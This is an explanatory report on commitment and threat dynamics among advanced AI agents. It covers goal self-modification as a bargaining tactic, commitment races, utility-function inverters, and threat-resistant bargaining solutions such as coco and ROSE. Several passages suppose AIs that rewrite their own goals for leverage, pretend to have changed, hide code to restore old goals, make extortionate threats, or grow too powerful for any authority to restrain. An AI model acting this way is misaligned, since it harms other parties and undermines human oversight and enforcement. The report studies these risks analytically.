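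In one bargaining example, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. One has altered its utility function so that receiving less than $80 would be terrible for it. The other will probably let it have the $80, but if both have made this change, neither will get anything.

Suppose that a fraction x of agents have made the change, that unchanged agents always yield to changed ones, and that two unchanged agents split the money evenly. A changed agent then averages 80(1 − x) dollars, and an unchanged agent averages 50(1 − x) + 20x dollars, so the change pays as long as x is below 60%. At 60%, both kinds of agent average $32, whereas everyone would get $50 if nobody had changed.

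The argument applies to both sides of blackmail. A blackmailer needs its victim to believe that it will do harm if the victim refuses to pay and refrain if the victim pays. It could convince the victim by publicly changing itself so that it would hate to break its word. A potential victim could change itself so that it would hate to give in, and blackmailers who knew this would probably leave it alone. But Miller and colleagues admit that blackmail is hard to define. An agent that hated all conditional demands might refuse to pay for a coffee, or to buy off an enemy when that would be worthwhile.

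They present these cases as exceptions to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If clever agents see the advantage of changing their goals and less clever ones don't, intelligence and goals are no longer independent. Their objection applies only to a strong version of the thesis, which says that the two are independent in every environment. The argument about bargaining doesn't depend on whether this objection succeeds.

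The weakest part of this argument is its requirement that others can see the change. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could show its code, or rewrite it to make its goals easier to read. A group of AIs could also submit their code to a trusted program that reveals only their utility functions. Even without disclosure, an agent's actions may gradually reveal what it wants. But others can learn little from the code of a neural network, and an agent's conduct is poor evidence about a threat it has not yet had to carry out.

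The AI would do even better if others believed it had changed when it had not, because it could then collect the concessions without ever having to act on the new goals. Other agents will know this and look for evidence that is hard to fake. They may also suspect that the AI has hidden code that will restore its old goals later. An AI that has changed has reason to fear this too, since the restoration would be a disaster by the standard of its new goals. Miller and colleagues expect such an agent to spend resources searching itself for traps left by its former self. This search and the doubts of others reduce what the agent can gain by changing.

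### Limits on a lone committer

An agent that commits itself gives up the ability to respond to news, even if no other agent is making commitments. Suppose a responder binds herself to accept nothing less than $6, and the prize turns out to be $5. No agreement is possible, although both players would have been happy to share the $5. She could have avoided this by demanding 60% of whatever the prize was, but only if she had foreseen the problem. Exceptions help only up to a point, because the other side can argue about whether each one applies.

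Changing one's goals carries a further danger, which Miller and colleagues illustrate with an AI that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks. Both change their goals to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally so that they can trust each other. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and that threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip under their new goals. The first AI agreed to each change, but it now works against the only thing it originally wanted. It could have protected itself by adopting new goals that ruled out any later change that would be a loss under its original goals.

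Mistakes about the other side do the most harm when a failed demand is disastrous. Suppose driver A thinks B is 99% likely to swerve, but the true probability is 95%. A expects a payoff of 3.95 from committing but averages −0.25, which is worse than the 2 from a coin toss. An error of the same size about a $6 demand in the Ultimatum game would cost the responder only 24 cents on average. The other side may also have alternatives the committer doesn't know about. If Schelling's buyer bets that he won't pay more than $16,000 and the seller already has an offer of $17,000, the buyer loses a house he values at $20,000.

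*To Commit or not to Commit* (Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann, 2014) tested a model with hidden information of this kind, in which two parties negotiate over a shared benefit and neither knows the other's costs. The model predicts that they will agree less often if one of them can commit beforehand. In the laboratory, the effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for people who were not simply maximizing their payoffs.

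Reputation can support a commitment, because an agent that has always carried out its threats is easier to believe. But a reputation for demanding 80% can also drive others away if they can deal with someone else. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* describes a model in which several parties can each vow to reject any proposal that gives them too little. If everyone must consent, there is always an equilibrium in which some of the gains are lost, whereas if a majority is enough, every equilibrium is efficient, probably because the others can leave out a party that asks for too much.

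An agent that can rewrite its goals may also find it harder to build a reputation. Miller and colleagues point out that such an agent could break a promise and then change itself so that others would trust its next one. This gives it less to lose by cheating, so a good record is weaker evidence of its honesty. Others might even distrust an agent because it could have made itself honest and chose not to.

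Being easy to read also has a disadvantage. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but if unsure which it is, will only raid the fields. If everyone knows that the AI cannot lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so an attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. It therefore loses the castle half the time. If it could lie, the attacker would be unsure and the AI would lose only some crops each time, which may well be better on average. An agent that opens its code to prove one commitment may give away other facts it would rather hide.

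Finally, a commitment has no effect on a counterpart that doesn't know about it. Suppose that drivers who see A's missing steering wheel always swerve, while those who don't look go straight half the time. A's commitment beats the coin toss only if more than 94% of drivers look. Some may lack the means or the time to inspect A. Others may avoid looking because they would have to swerve if they saw the wheel was missing. That also gives them a reason to commit early themselves.

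Some counterparts may also see a commitment and not react to it. Chlaß and Miettinen report that Chen and colleagues varied whether responders learned of the proposer's commitment before making their own. Knowing about it did not change what the responders committed to, even though ignoring it could leave both players with no deal.

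## The race to commit first

A driver who throws out the steering wheel wins at Chicken only if the other driver finds out while still able to swerve, so both drivers have a reason to commit first. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo bases a general argument about advanced AI on this incentive. He calls his claims vague and weakly held, and he does not think disaster is the default outcome. But he would not be surprised if working out how AIs should bargain proved even more important than giving them the right goals.

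### From bullying to haste

The argument is about consequentialists, a word Kokotajlo uses narrowly for agents that look only at the expected consequences of their options and ignore how they came to have those options. If a mugger demands such an agent's wallet, the agent compares losing the wallet with getting hurt, and ignores the fact that the mugger created the choice.

Kokotajlo describes these agents as both bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. They also give in to credible threats, because once such a threat has been made, giving in has better consequences than resisting. Concern for reputation can restrain both behaviors. Even a narrow consequentialist will refuse to hand over its lunch money if paying once would bring the bully back every day. The worry is about cases where the stakes are too high, or reputation matters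 too little, for that concern to restrain them.

When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can make the threat, and the other does best to give way once it learns of the commitment. An agent that only wants to be left alone can protect itself by committing never to give in, but it too must act before the other side commits to a threat.

Kokotajlo thinks an agent can gain by committing first even when the agents interact repeatedly. He cites the folk theorem for repeated games. Roughly, patient players can sustain almost any division that gives each more than it could secure alone. If agents A and B both expect A to punish B forever for departing from A's favourite division, B does best to stick to it. But the theorem shows only that such an arrangement can last, not that the agent who commits first will get its favourite.

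Agents that take longer to think can learn more about the world and about what others consider fair, so they would all do better if everyone took their time. But each gains by committing a little before the others. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns and a pot of money grows each time one of them passes. Either player can end the game on their turn and take the larger share. Both do well if they pass many times, but each wants to stop just before the other does. If they reason backwards from the last turn, the first player stops immediately.

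Suppose two agents will divide a prize worth 10. Each can commit on Monday, when it knows little, or on Friday, after working out what the other is likely to accept. If both wait, each gets 5. If only one commits on Monday, the other learns of it and gives way, so the first gets 7 and the other gets 3. If both commit on Monday, there is a 30% chance that their demands clash and neither gets anything. Otherwise each gets 5, so each averages 3.5.

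| | B commits on Monday | B waits until Friday |
|---|---|---|
| **A commits on Monday** | 3.5, 3.5 | 7, 3 |
| **A waits until Friday** | 3, 7 | 5, 5 |

Whatever B does, A does better by committing on Monday, and the same is true of B. Both therefore commit on Monday and average 3.5 instead of 5. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means taking time to think.

The result holds only if haste is not too dangerous. If the chance of a clash were above 40%, an agent that was sure the other would commit on Monday would do better to wait. The race would then be a game of Chicken, and an agent would hurry only if it thought the other might wait. The result also depends on the second agent giving way. If B waits but gives way less than 71% of the time, and neither gets anything when B refuses, A does better by waiting too. Yudkowsky disputes this second assumption, arguing that only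 agents who respond foolishly to commitments would race.

### Logical time

In this argument, "first" refers to the order in which information reaches the players, not the order of their choices by the clock. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* explains that game theorists call two choices simultaneous if each player chooses without knowing the other's choice. So two firms that submit sealed bids on different days bid simultaneously.

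An AI agent may be able to work out what another agent will choose before the other has chosen. *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Abram Demski, 2018) describes this with an informal notion called logical time. Suppose a chess player considers moving her bishop, plays the game forward in her head, sees that she would lose, and makes a different move. The imagined game comes earlier in logical time than her real move, because the move depends on how the imagined game turned out. Likewise, an agent that predicts a decision is later in logical time than that decision, even if the decision is still a week away.

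Suppose A is a ten-line program that will demand 60% of a resource on Thursday and refuse anything less. On Tuesday, B, a far more capable agent, reads A's program and works out what A will do. If B is a narrow consequentialist, it settles for 40% that same day. B acted two days before A, but A's commitment still came first, because B's choice depended on A's but not the reverse.

B lost because it knew more. A could not have predicted B, so nothing B committed to could have changed A's demand. B adapted because only it could. Demski observes that agents trying to predict each other compete to be later in logical time, although in Chicken an agent in some sense wants to be earlier.

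A simple agent does not always win this way. Another agent has to make the effort to predict it, and the simple agent must be able to do enough damage. If A's refusal would leave B only 3 worse off, A cannot get B to give up more than 3. A also has to choose its demand without knowing much about B, so it may ask for so much that B does better without a deal.

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) describes the underlying difficulty as a trade-off. An agent that lets its choice depend on what it learns about the other side can avoid a fight, but the other side can then steer that choice. Just by thinking about the other agent, even if it only makes a rough guess at the other's plans or works through some basic game theory, an agent may learn something it would have been better off not knowing. It might commit after a few seconds' thought to avoid learning more. Kokotajlo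 expects similar pressure on narrow consequentialists to become updateless, which means following whatever policy looked best before they made their observations.

Soto does not claim that every advanced AI would commit so hastily. An agent that expects others to be stubborn has less reason to commit hastily than one that expects them to yield. He thinks the outcome depends on what the agents believe about each other before they have learned much, and he sees no good reason to expect those beliefs to match.

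### Two definitions of bullying

Kokotajlo's main example shows how agents with defensive aims could end up at war. Two AIs think for a while about game theory and commitment races, and each then changes itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

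Kokotajlo gives no figures, so this example uses invented ones. Two AIs, A and B, have to divide ten hours on a computing cluster. A gains 1 unit of utility from each hour it gets. B gains 2 units from each of its first five hours and nothing from further hours, because its work takes only five. If they don't agree, neither can use the cluster and both get 0.

B can therefore get 10 as long as A gets at most 5. Each hour A gets beyond 5 reduces B's amount by 2 units, until A has 10 and B has nothing.

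The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two agents' gains over the disagreement point.

| Hours for A | A's gain | B's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| **5** | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| **6** | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| **8** | 8 | 4 | 32 |

The product is largest when each AI gets five hours, which gives A 5 units and B 10.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution starts from the most that each agent could gain if the other got only its disagreement payoff. Here that maximum is 10 units for each agent. The solution then gives both agents the same fraction of their maximum, and makes that fraction as large as possible. The fraction here is two thirds, so A gets 6 hours and 40 minutes, B gets 3 hours and 20 minutes, and each gains about 6.67 units.

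Neither solution requires us to compare one agent's utility with the other's. Doubling all of B's utilities would not change the hours that either solution allots.

There is also a reasonable case for each solution. Suppose A could use no more than five hours. Both solutions would give A and B five hours each, which is all that either could use. Now suppose an upgrade lets A use all ten. The Nash solution still gives them five hours each, on the principle that if the agents would choose this split from the longer list of deals available after the upgrade, they have no reason to choose a different one from the shorter list. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A more time, because A could now gain more from the cluster.

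Suppose that A has adopted the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B the Nash solution. A claims 6.67 units, which takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, and B claims 10, which takes five hours. Together they want 11 hours and 40 minutes of a ten-hour session. If A gets 6.67 units, B can get at most 6.67, so by A's standard B is asking for 3.33 too many. If B gets 10, A can get at most 5, so by B's standard A is asking for 1.67 too many. Each would rather accept the other's solution than get nothing, but each has bound itself to punish the other for asking too much.

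If they had adopted each other's definitions, A would have claimed only 5 units and B only 6.67. Their claims would have been compatible, with 1 hour and 40 minutes left over. They clash only when each AI holds the definition that favours it. If each had picked one of the two definitions at random long before they met, they would clash a quarter of the time. But two AIs may meet many times over different resources, and if the punishment is all-out war, one clash is enough to start it. An AI that can guess what it will be bargaining over may also prefer the definition that gives it more.

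One reader of Kokotajlo's essay reported seeing something similar among people, when groups that had adopted slightly different principles for cooperating ended up punishing each other permanently. This is only an anecdote, but the people involved were trying hard to be rational.

### Adding exceptions

Kokotajlo expects readers to object that no intelligent agent would make such a foolish commitment, since even a person can see the danger and think of a better one. He replies that an agent is under pressure to commit before it has thought much, so it may not yet be as wise as we are about this subject. Even an AI wiser than us might make a mistake that nobody has anticipated.

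He also considers the hope that an AI that falls for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other silly arguments to act now, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He would like this to be true but doesn't think we should count on it. The hope looks weak because committing on Monday is the better choice for each agent in the example above, so an agent could follow that reasoning and still reject bad arguments for acting quickly.

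An obvious improvement is to make the commitment conditional. A could demand 60% unless it discovers that B has already committed to demanding 60%, in which case A will accept 40%. If both agents included this exception, they would not destroy the resource, because each would be willing to back down.

But if B learns of the exception before making its own commitment, it can commit unconditionally to demanding 60% and get it. This gives A a reason to leave the exception out, and B has the same reason. If both do so, they clash. Deciding whether to include the exception is therefore much like deciding whether to swerve.

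The AIs with different definitions of bullying could have avoided their war by making an exception for anyone who follows another reasonable definition of fairness. However, an agent that wanted more could then look for a definition that seemed reasonable and favoured it.

An agent may also need a long time to think of all the exceptions it should make. While thinking, it may realize that some other agent will threaten it whatever it commits to. A narrow consequentialist would then add an exception for that agent, which means giving in before it has received the threat.

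Conditional commitments are more useful when both sides make them. Dafoe and colleagues note that conditional commitments, each made by one party alone, can together amount to a joint commitment that binds everyone. For example, A and B might each promise to follow a particular bargaining procedure if the other has promised the same. Neither would lose anything to an agent that had made no such promise. A and B would still have to settle on the same procedure, which the AIs sharing the cluster failed to do.

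### Refusing to look

Driver B can wear a blindfold to defend against driver A throwing out its steering wheel. A then gains nothing by doing so, because B won't see it. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out its wheel.

They can still crash. A blindfolded driver has to rely on what they already believe. With the payoffs used earlier, they should go straight if they think the other driver has less than about a 5% chance of going straight. If both drivers believe this about each other, both go straight and crash. The blindfold is itself a kind of commitment, since it binds the driver to act on present beliefs whatever the other driver does.

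B also has to put the blindfold on first, because it deters A only if A notices it before throwing out the steering wheel. If A has already thrown the wheel out, the blindfold only prevents B from seeing the danger.

B might add a scanner that beeps when A swerves. This would show B what A is doing without revealing whether A still has a steering wheel. B could then go straight on hearing a beep and swerve if no beep came in time. This protects B from a crash, but it also makes B responsive to A again. If A knew about the scanner, it could keep going and leave B to swerve.

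An AI could refuse to look by not inspecting or simulating the other agent. But it might still work out what the other agent will do from general reasoning about its situation. Refusing to look also doesn't stop the other agent from studying the AI and adapting to what it finds.

### A solution withdrawn in four days

The online essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (12 April 2025) proposed a solution based on refusing to look. "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence. The essay is about acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate bargain by predicting or simulating one another. Kokotajlo thinks commitment races are especially intense in this setting because others in effect observe an agent's thoughts, so it cannot bluff.

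The essay's author argued that superintelligent agents would have plenty of time to think. An agent must commit before it examines the other agent's commitment, and before it uses so much computing power that the other can no longer simulate it, but neither deadline is urgent. The author also dismissed very simple agents that had committed in a hurry. Some would be powerless, and others would have been made by cleverer agents, so the bargaining would really be with their makers.

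The proposal was that each agent should commit to a roughly equal share without looking, and respond to excessive demands with limited punishment. Suppose two agents are dividing a pie and each commits to taking 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, then destroys a further half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each punishment triggers another, but the punishments shrink at every step, and each side ends up with 47%.

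The second punishment is necessary because the first leaves a greedy agent no worse off. An agent that demanded 70% would get at least 49%, which is the most it could have got anyway, and it would do very well against anyone who asked for only 30%.

In this example, the demands exceed the pie by 2 points and the agents lose 6. Under the same rule, a larger excess destroys much more. If each side demanded 60%, each would get 20%, and if each demanded two thirds, neither would get anything. The method therefore relies on the agents guessing each other's demands accurately, which the author expected superintelligences to do.

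The day after posting the essay, the author lowered their estimate of the chance that the solution would work to 75%, because an agent deciding what to commit to might accidentally imagine the other side accurately enough to be influenced by it. Three days later, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw.

Suppose A bound itself to demand 90% long ago, without considering how B would respond. Refusing would gain B nothing, because A's decision didn't depend on what B would do. B would do better with an exception that lets it yield to agents like A, provided they committed before they could have known about the exception. The exception seems safe, because it excludes anyone who commits in order to take advantage of it. But other agents can reason as B does and add the same exception. The agents that bound themselves without thinking would then do best, and the race could start again.

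The exception would be hard to apply, because an agent that had committed out of cunning would try to pass it off as ignorance. The author also left open whether refusing might somehow influence even very simple agents. The proposal was left with the more modest hope that limited punishment would keep small overlaps between demands from turning into disasters.

### The cost of haste

An agent that makes a binding commitment can't respond to what it learns later. An AI that knows little might therefore be much more reluctant to commit than a person swearing an oath they could still break.

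Suppose that in the earlier example, committing on Monday leads to mistakes that lose an agent 1 unit on average. Committing alone is now worth 6, which is better than the 5 from waiting together. But if both commit on Monday, each averages 2.5, which is worse than the 3 an agent gets by waiting while the other commits. So an agent should hurry only if it thinks the other is likely enough to wait. If the mistakes lose it 3 units, it should wait whatever the other does, and there is no race.

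Kokotajlo accepts that agents will weigh the value of learning more against the advantage of committing early. He claims only that they will commit sooner than would be best for them as a group. The objection is therefore about how much agents lose by committing before they learn more, and that loss could be large enough to prevent a race in many cases.

But an agent that has barely started thinking will struggle to estimate how much its ignorance could hurt it. A better estimate would take more thinking, which the race discourages. Agents that foresee the consequences of a commitment well will make fewer mistakes, so they can risk committing earlier. This partly offsets the advantage of simple agents like the ten-line program.

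### Why people seldom fight like this

People rarely make brutal threats or fight ruinous battles over who gives way, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons to doubt that the same will be true of advanced AIs.

Kokotajlo expects AIs to find it easier than humans do to bind themselves and to convince others that they are committed. He contrasts them with Inigo Montoya, the fictional swordsman who devotes his life to avenging his father. Montoya could not simply decide to be so committed, and became so only because his father was murdered.

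Some AIs may also be hard to retaliate against, which would make threats safer for them. Concern for reputation may do less to deter an AI from giving in if a single threat is severe enough, or if the AI doesn't expect to meet other powerful agents who would exploit its record. Kokotajlo points out that people make terrible threats and fight destructive wars, especially where no government can stop them.

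He illustrates the danger of easy commitment with a story about a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets. The threat was harmless because she couldn't bind herself to carry it out.

Kidnapping supports his point about government. Most people would probably pay a ransom to free someone they loved, yet kidnapping is uncommon in most countries, largely because the police catch kidnappers. Potential victims are safe even though they would give in. If the same is true of other threats, the risk of threats between AIs depends on whether anyone can enforce rules against AIs that make them. AIs under effective laws might threaten each other no more than people do, whereas AIs too powerful for any authority to restrain would be more like rival states.

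People can also usually step in before a quarrel goes too far. Agents that automatically carry out threats weaken this safeguard, and Hammond and colleagues warn that conflicting commitments by other parties could make matters worse.

### Putting the question off

Agents might avoid the race by committing now only to a procedure for dealing with other agents, and leaving the difficult decisions until they meet. For example, the two sides could first agree on the relevant facts and then apply the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution. They could keep learning before they met, because the procedure would use whatever they knew by then.

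This would help with some mistakes, such as being wrong about how much there is to divide. But the agents would still have to choose between the two solutions and agree on how to settle disputes about the facts. An AI would also need a way to deal with reasonable agents that preferred a different procedure. If it agreed to reconsider whenever another agent gave it a good enough reason, others would have an incentive to search for reasons that persuaded it.

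An AI could also resolve not to think about what hostile agents might do until it had studied bargaining more generally. This would reduce the risk of learning about a threat before it knew how to respond, but other agents could still make commitments while it studied. To be safe from those commitments, the AI would have to decide in advance to ignore them, which would itself be an early commitment.

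The other side may also refuse to wait. Car dealers sometimes say that a price is good only if the buyer accepts it immediately. An AI could likewise withdraw its offer if the other agent took more than a few moments to think, leaving that agent with only the responses it had already worked out.

In the example with Monday and Friday, both agents would sign an enforceable agreement to wait, because each would get 5 instead of 3.5. To do so, they must know about each other and be able to check that neither has already committed. An outside authority could help by enforcing a delay before any commitment becomes binding, but only for agents it can monitor. Two AIs that develop separately and meet years later, as in Kokotajlo's example, could not have made such an agreement before they committed.

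## Utility-function inverters: agents that threaten to bring about what others least want

An agent that expects others to make demands on it might work out what they would hate most and prepare to cause it. In a comment on Kokotajlo's essay, Yudkowsky wrote that if someone demands $6 from him in the Ultimatum game when he thinks $5 is fair, he doesn't see himself as at war with them or look for ways to turn their utility function against them. He also guessed at a rule that children would learn in dath ilan, the fictional society in *Planecrash*: "destroy all utility-function inverters (but do not invert their own utility functions)". His reason was that nobody should want a reality full of inverters.

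A utility-function inverter is an agent that works out what another agent values and threatens to bring about the opposite. It threatens to pursue the victim's utility function multiplied by −1, which reverses the ranking of outcomes so that the victim's worst comes first. It makes the threat only to win a concession, and need not hate the victim or care about the outcome for its own sake.

### Worse than losing everything

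Agents that compete for resources also hurt each other, but they have no reason to do more damage than the competition requires. For example, an AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants people to live happily might both need the same land and steel. If the paperclip AI wins, it may leave no people alive, but it won't spend effort making anyone suffer, since suffering produces no paperclips.

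Suppose the other AI assigns 100 to a world of happy people, 0 to an empty world and −100 to a world of people in agony. A competitor can lower its outcome from 100 to 0, but an inverter can threaten to lower it to −100.

An AI whose utility is the number of paperclips is much harder to threaten in this way. Its worst possible outcome is to have no paperclips, which an ordinary defeat could bring about anyway. An agent is more exposed if it regards some outcomes as worse than nothing, as most people do.

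An inverter also needs to know what its victim values. Any burglar can threaten to smash the television, but only someone who knew the householder well would threaten to burn her late mother's letters. Traders also need to know what the other side wants, so an agent that hides its values from inverters will also miss some good deals. Miller and colleagues suggested that AIs might let others read their utility functions in order to win trust, but this would show an inverter what to threaten.

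### What a threat is worth

A model from John Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) shows how an agent could gain from such threats. Nash wasn't writing about inverters, and Yudkowsky's comment doesn't mention Nash, so applying the model to inverters is this report's inference.

Two players can share a surplus S if they agree. Before they bargain, each commits to a threat that it will carry out if they fail to agree. The two threats together determine the disagreement payoffs, d1 for player 1 and d2 for player 2. We assume that utility is transferable, which means that the players can pay each other in something they value equally, such as money. Each then gets its disagreement payoff plus half of whatever agreement adds, so player 1 gets

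d1 + (S − d1 − d2)/2 = (S + d1 − d2)/2.

Player 1 gains half a point for every point it takes off d2 and loses half a point for every point it takes off d1. Player 1 therefore benefits from a threat whenever carrying it out would hurt Player 2 more than Player 1, even if it would hurt both badly.

Let S be 10. If both players walk away when talks fail, each disagreement payoff is 0 and they split the surplus 5:5. Suppose player 1 finds an attack that would lower its own payoff by 1 and player 2's by 7. Agreement is then worth 18 more to the pair than failure, and each gets 9 of that, so player 1 ends up with 8 and player 2 with 2. If player 1 had understood player 2 less well, an attack with the same loss to itself might have lowered player 2's payoff by only 3, and the split would have been 6:4. In this example, knowing what player 2 dreads raises player 1's payoff by 2.

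Player 2 can arm itself in the same way, which brings the split back to 5:5. But if talks now fail, each player loses 1 by attacking and 7 from the other's attack, so both end up with −8 instead of 0.

Nash's players always reach a deal, so these preparations never hurt them. Ellingsen and Miettinen's negotiators often don't. If talks fail one time in ten, whatever the players have prepared, their average payoffs are:

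| | Player 2 arms | Player 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 arms** | 3.7, 3.7 | 7.1, 1.1 |
| **Player 1 does not** | 1.1, 7.1 | 4.5, 4.5 |

Each does better by arming, whatever the other does. Both therefore arm and average 3.7 instead of 4.5, which makes this another Prisoner's Dilemma.

The result depends on player 2 giving in. If player 2 would never give in, player 1 would lose 1 by attacking and gain nothing. But refusing is a serious risk for player 2, because player 1 loses so little by carrying out the threat.

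### A fair split that rewards threats

Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai's *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2013) proposed the coco value, short for "cooperative-competitive", as a way to divide the gains in games where players can pay each other. To compute it, we find the largest total payoff the two players could reach together, then imagine a purely competitive game in which each tries to maximize its own payoff minus the other's. A player's coco value is half of the largest total plus half of its margin in the competitive game. This is Nash's formula with the margin in place of d1 − d2.

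As a small example, a mechanic has a free day, and the owner of a nearby factory has a broken machine. She chooses what to do, and he can only pay her. Before any payment, the results are:

| Mechanic's choice | Mechanic | Owner | Total | Mechanic minus owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Take another job** | $400 | $0 | $400 | $400 |
| **Repair the machine** | $0 | $1,200 | $1,200 | −$1,200 |
| **Wreck the factory** | $0 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000 |

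The largest total is $1,200 and her largest margin is $1,000. Her coco value is half their sum, or $1,100, so she repairs the machine and he pays her $1,100, which leaves him $100. If she couldn't wreck the factory, her largest margin would be $400 and she would get $800. Being able to wreck it earns her an extra $300, although she never does it.

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, an online essay by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, warns that sharing gains by the coco value would encourage everyone to invent worse ways of hurting each other. Under this rule, a player who acquires a button that the other side would pay $1,000 to keep unpressed can demand $500, even if the player doesn't care about pressing it.

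The coco value is the only one that satisfies a certain set of reasonable-sounding conditions, so anyone who wants a different answer has to drop one of them. Diffractor drops the condition that having more options should never leave a player worse off. That condition already looks doubtful in Chicken, where if someone fits a steering wheel to a car that never had one, other drivers will start asking its driver to swerve some of the time. Diffractor would pay a great deal to stop someone who couldn't help doing harm, but doesn't think this is a reason to pay someone who could have done something else.

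The mechanic would have to give up the other job to wreck the factory, so she would not want to carry out her threat if talks broke down. Diffractor's first alternative starts from what the players would do for their own benefit if they failed to agree, and splits any further gain equally. She would take the other job, so she starts from $400 and he starts from $0. After the split, she has $800 and he has $400.

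When both players can act, however, there may be many such starting points, and the essay gives no rule for choosing among them. One commenter suggested using whatever happens when bargaining fails, but noted that players who always agree would never find out what that is.

The starting point can also change abruptly. Suppose a rival of the factory offers the mechanic $401 to wreck it. If talks fail, wrecking it is now her best option by one dollar, so the bargaining starts from $401 for her and −$1,000 for the owner. An equal split of the gain gives her about $1,300, $500 more than before. The commenter noticed that agents would have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining if doing so improved their starting point. An AI able to edit its own goals might need to give itself only a very slight preference for destruction to gain this advantage.

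### The ROSE value

In September 2022, Diffractor proposed another solution on the forum LessWrong, called the ROSE value, for "random-order surplus extraction". In the mechanic's case, the owner pays her just enough to make repairing the machine better for her than her best alternative. She gets $400 and perhaps a cent more, and he keeps about $800. Her ability to wreck the factory earns her nothing. If the rival offers her $401 to wreck the factory, her share rises by only a dollar.

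When both players can act, we first suppose that one of them moves first. The first player chooses a move and assumes that, without a payment, the second would choose the response that is best for itself. The first player then pays the second just enough to choose the response with the highest total payoff instead, and keeps the rest. We find the most the first player can get this way and give the second player what remains of the largest total the pair could reach. We then repeat the calculation with the order reversed, and each player's ROSE value is the average of its two results.

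We can apply this to the earlier surplus of 10, assuming that the joint project gives each player 5 if both take part. Player 1 can also launch its attack alongside any other move. If player 1 goes first and takes part without attacking, player 2 takes part too, and both get 5. If player 1 also attacks, player 2's best payoff falls by 7, so player 2 will accept less. But the total falls by 8, so player 1 ends up with 4. The attack doesn't help player 1 when player 2 goes first either, so the ROSE value is 5 each, whereas the coco value is 8 for player 1 and 2 for player 2.

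Diffractor proved that, in games where only one player can act, this is the only solution that meets five conditions. One is that giving a player a way to destroy the other's utility without losing any of its own must not change the result. Another is that no player gets less than it could secure alone. Diffractor found a similar proof for games where both players act, but was not fully satisfied with it because the conditions it needs are less obvious.

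The ROSE value gives up the coco value's reward for new options, and because it ignores what people could destroy, it can also easily underpay them for what they have already created. The mechanic's repair creates $1,200, but she gets no more than she could have earned elsewhere. One of Diffractor's readers gave the example of a baker who will throw away a loaf if a customer doesn't take it. His best alternative is worth nothing, so he gets one cent. To cover $1 of ingredients, he has to agree on a price before he bakes, when he can still decide not to.

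Some games also have more than one ROSE point, so the players still have to bargain over which to choose. Diffractor suggests applying the same method to that disagreement, and expects the amount at stake to shrink quickly with each round.

Diffractor claims that ROSE resists threats, but not that it defeats all of them. It protects only against threats of harm that the threatener has no wish to do. If the mechanic came to enjoy wrecking factories as much as earning $700, her ROSE value would be $700. An AI that edited its goals to enjoy destruction could therefore still gain from threats, just as it could pass Parfit's test by turning its threats into warnings. Diffractor also described conditional threats that might still work against ROSE, and later reported progress on a replacement.

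Giving such agents nothing would be dangerous, as Diffractor found when extending the method to larger groups. In one example, several people share a house with a bomb that will go off unless someone puts a dollar in it. Diffractor treats the bomb as a player that loses 1 if it does not explode and nothing if it does. The first version of the method gave the bomb slightly more than −1. The bomb would do better by exploding, so the residents would lose everything to save a dollar. Diffractor then changed the method so that every player gets at least what it can secure on its own.

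### Destroying inverters without inverting them

Yudkowsky's rule is to get rid of inverters and never use their method. People can follow it without agreeing on how to divide a surplus. But destroying an inverter may take a lot of resources, and sacrificing resources to hurt someone who has broken a rule sounds a lot like carrying out a threat.

Whether a vow to destroy an inverter is a threat depends on how dangerous the inverter is. If it would go on to do its victims 12 units of harm and destroying it would do them 5, they gain 7 by destroying it, even if no other inverter hears about it. Dath ilan exiles murderers for the same reason. If the inverter would do only 3 units of harm, destroying it is worthwhile only if that discourages others. The victims would then be harming themselves to punish it, and a vow to do so is a threat by Parfit's definition. Yudkowsky's wording covers both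 cases, although his reason for the rule fits the more dangerous inverter better.

Destroying an inverter removes the danger whether or not it minds being destroyed. Inverting it depends on its preferences, because nobody can get a concession by threatening an outcome that the target doesn't mind. Someone who only wants to remove the danger will use the easiest method that works, which might be to disarm the inverter or lock it up, whereas someone who wants leverage will look for whatever the inverter finds worst. If an inverter values its own survival above everything else, destroying it to remove the danger also brings about what it least wants, but only as a side effect.

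The distinction also matters to bystanders. If an inverter wants its own citizens to flourish, threatening it with what it least wants means threatening to hurt those citizens, whereas destroying the inverter might leave them unharmed.

Threatening back may not achieve much. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice has a button that destroys Bob's $10,000 and costs her $500 to press. Under Nash's formula, this lets her demand $4,750. Bob's counterthreat lowers her demand only to $4,250, and it raises their combined loss if talks fail from $10,500 to $13,500. The essay views counterthreats more favourably, because Bob's reduces the damage Alice's threat would do to him from $20 to $4.40 for every dollar it cost her, which makes extortion less attractive. But it also warns that counterthreats may escalate a conflict.

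The limited punishment in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* is closer to Yudkowsky's rule, because nobody has to find out what the greedy agent least wants.

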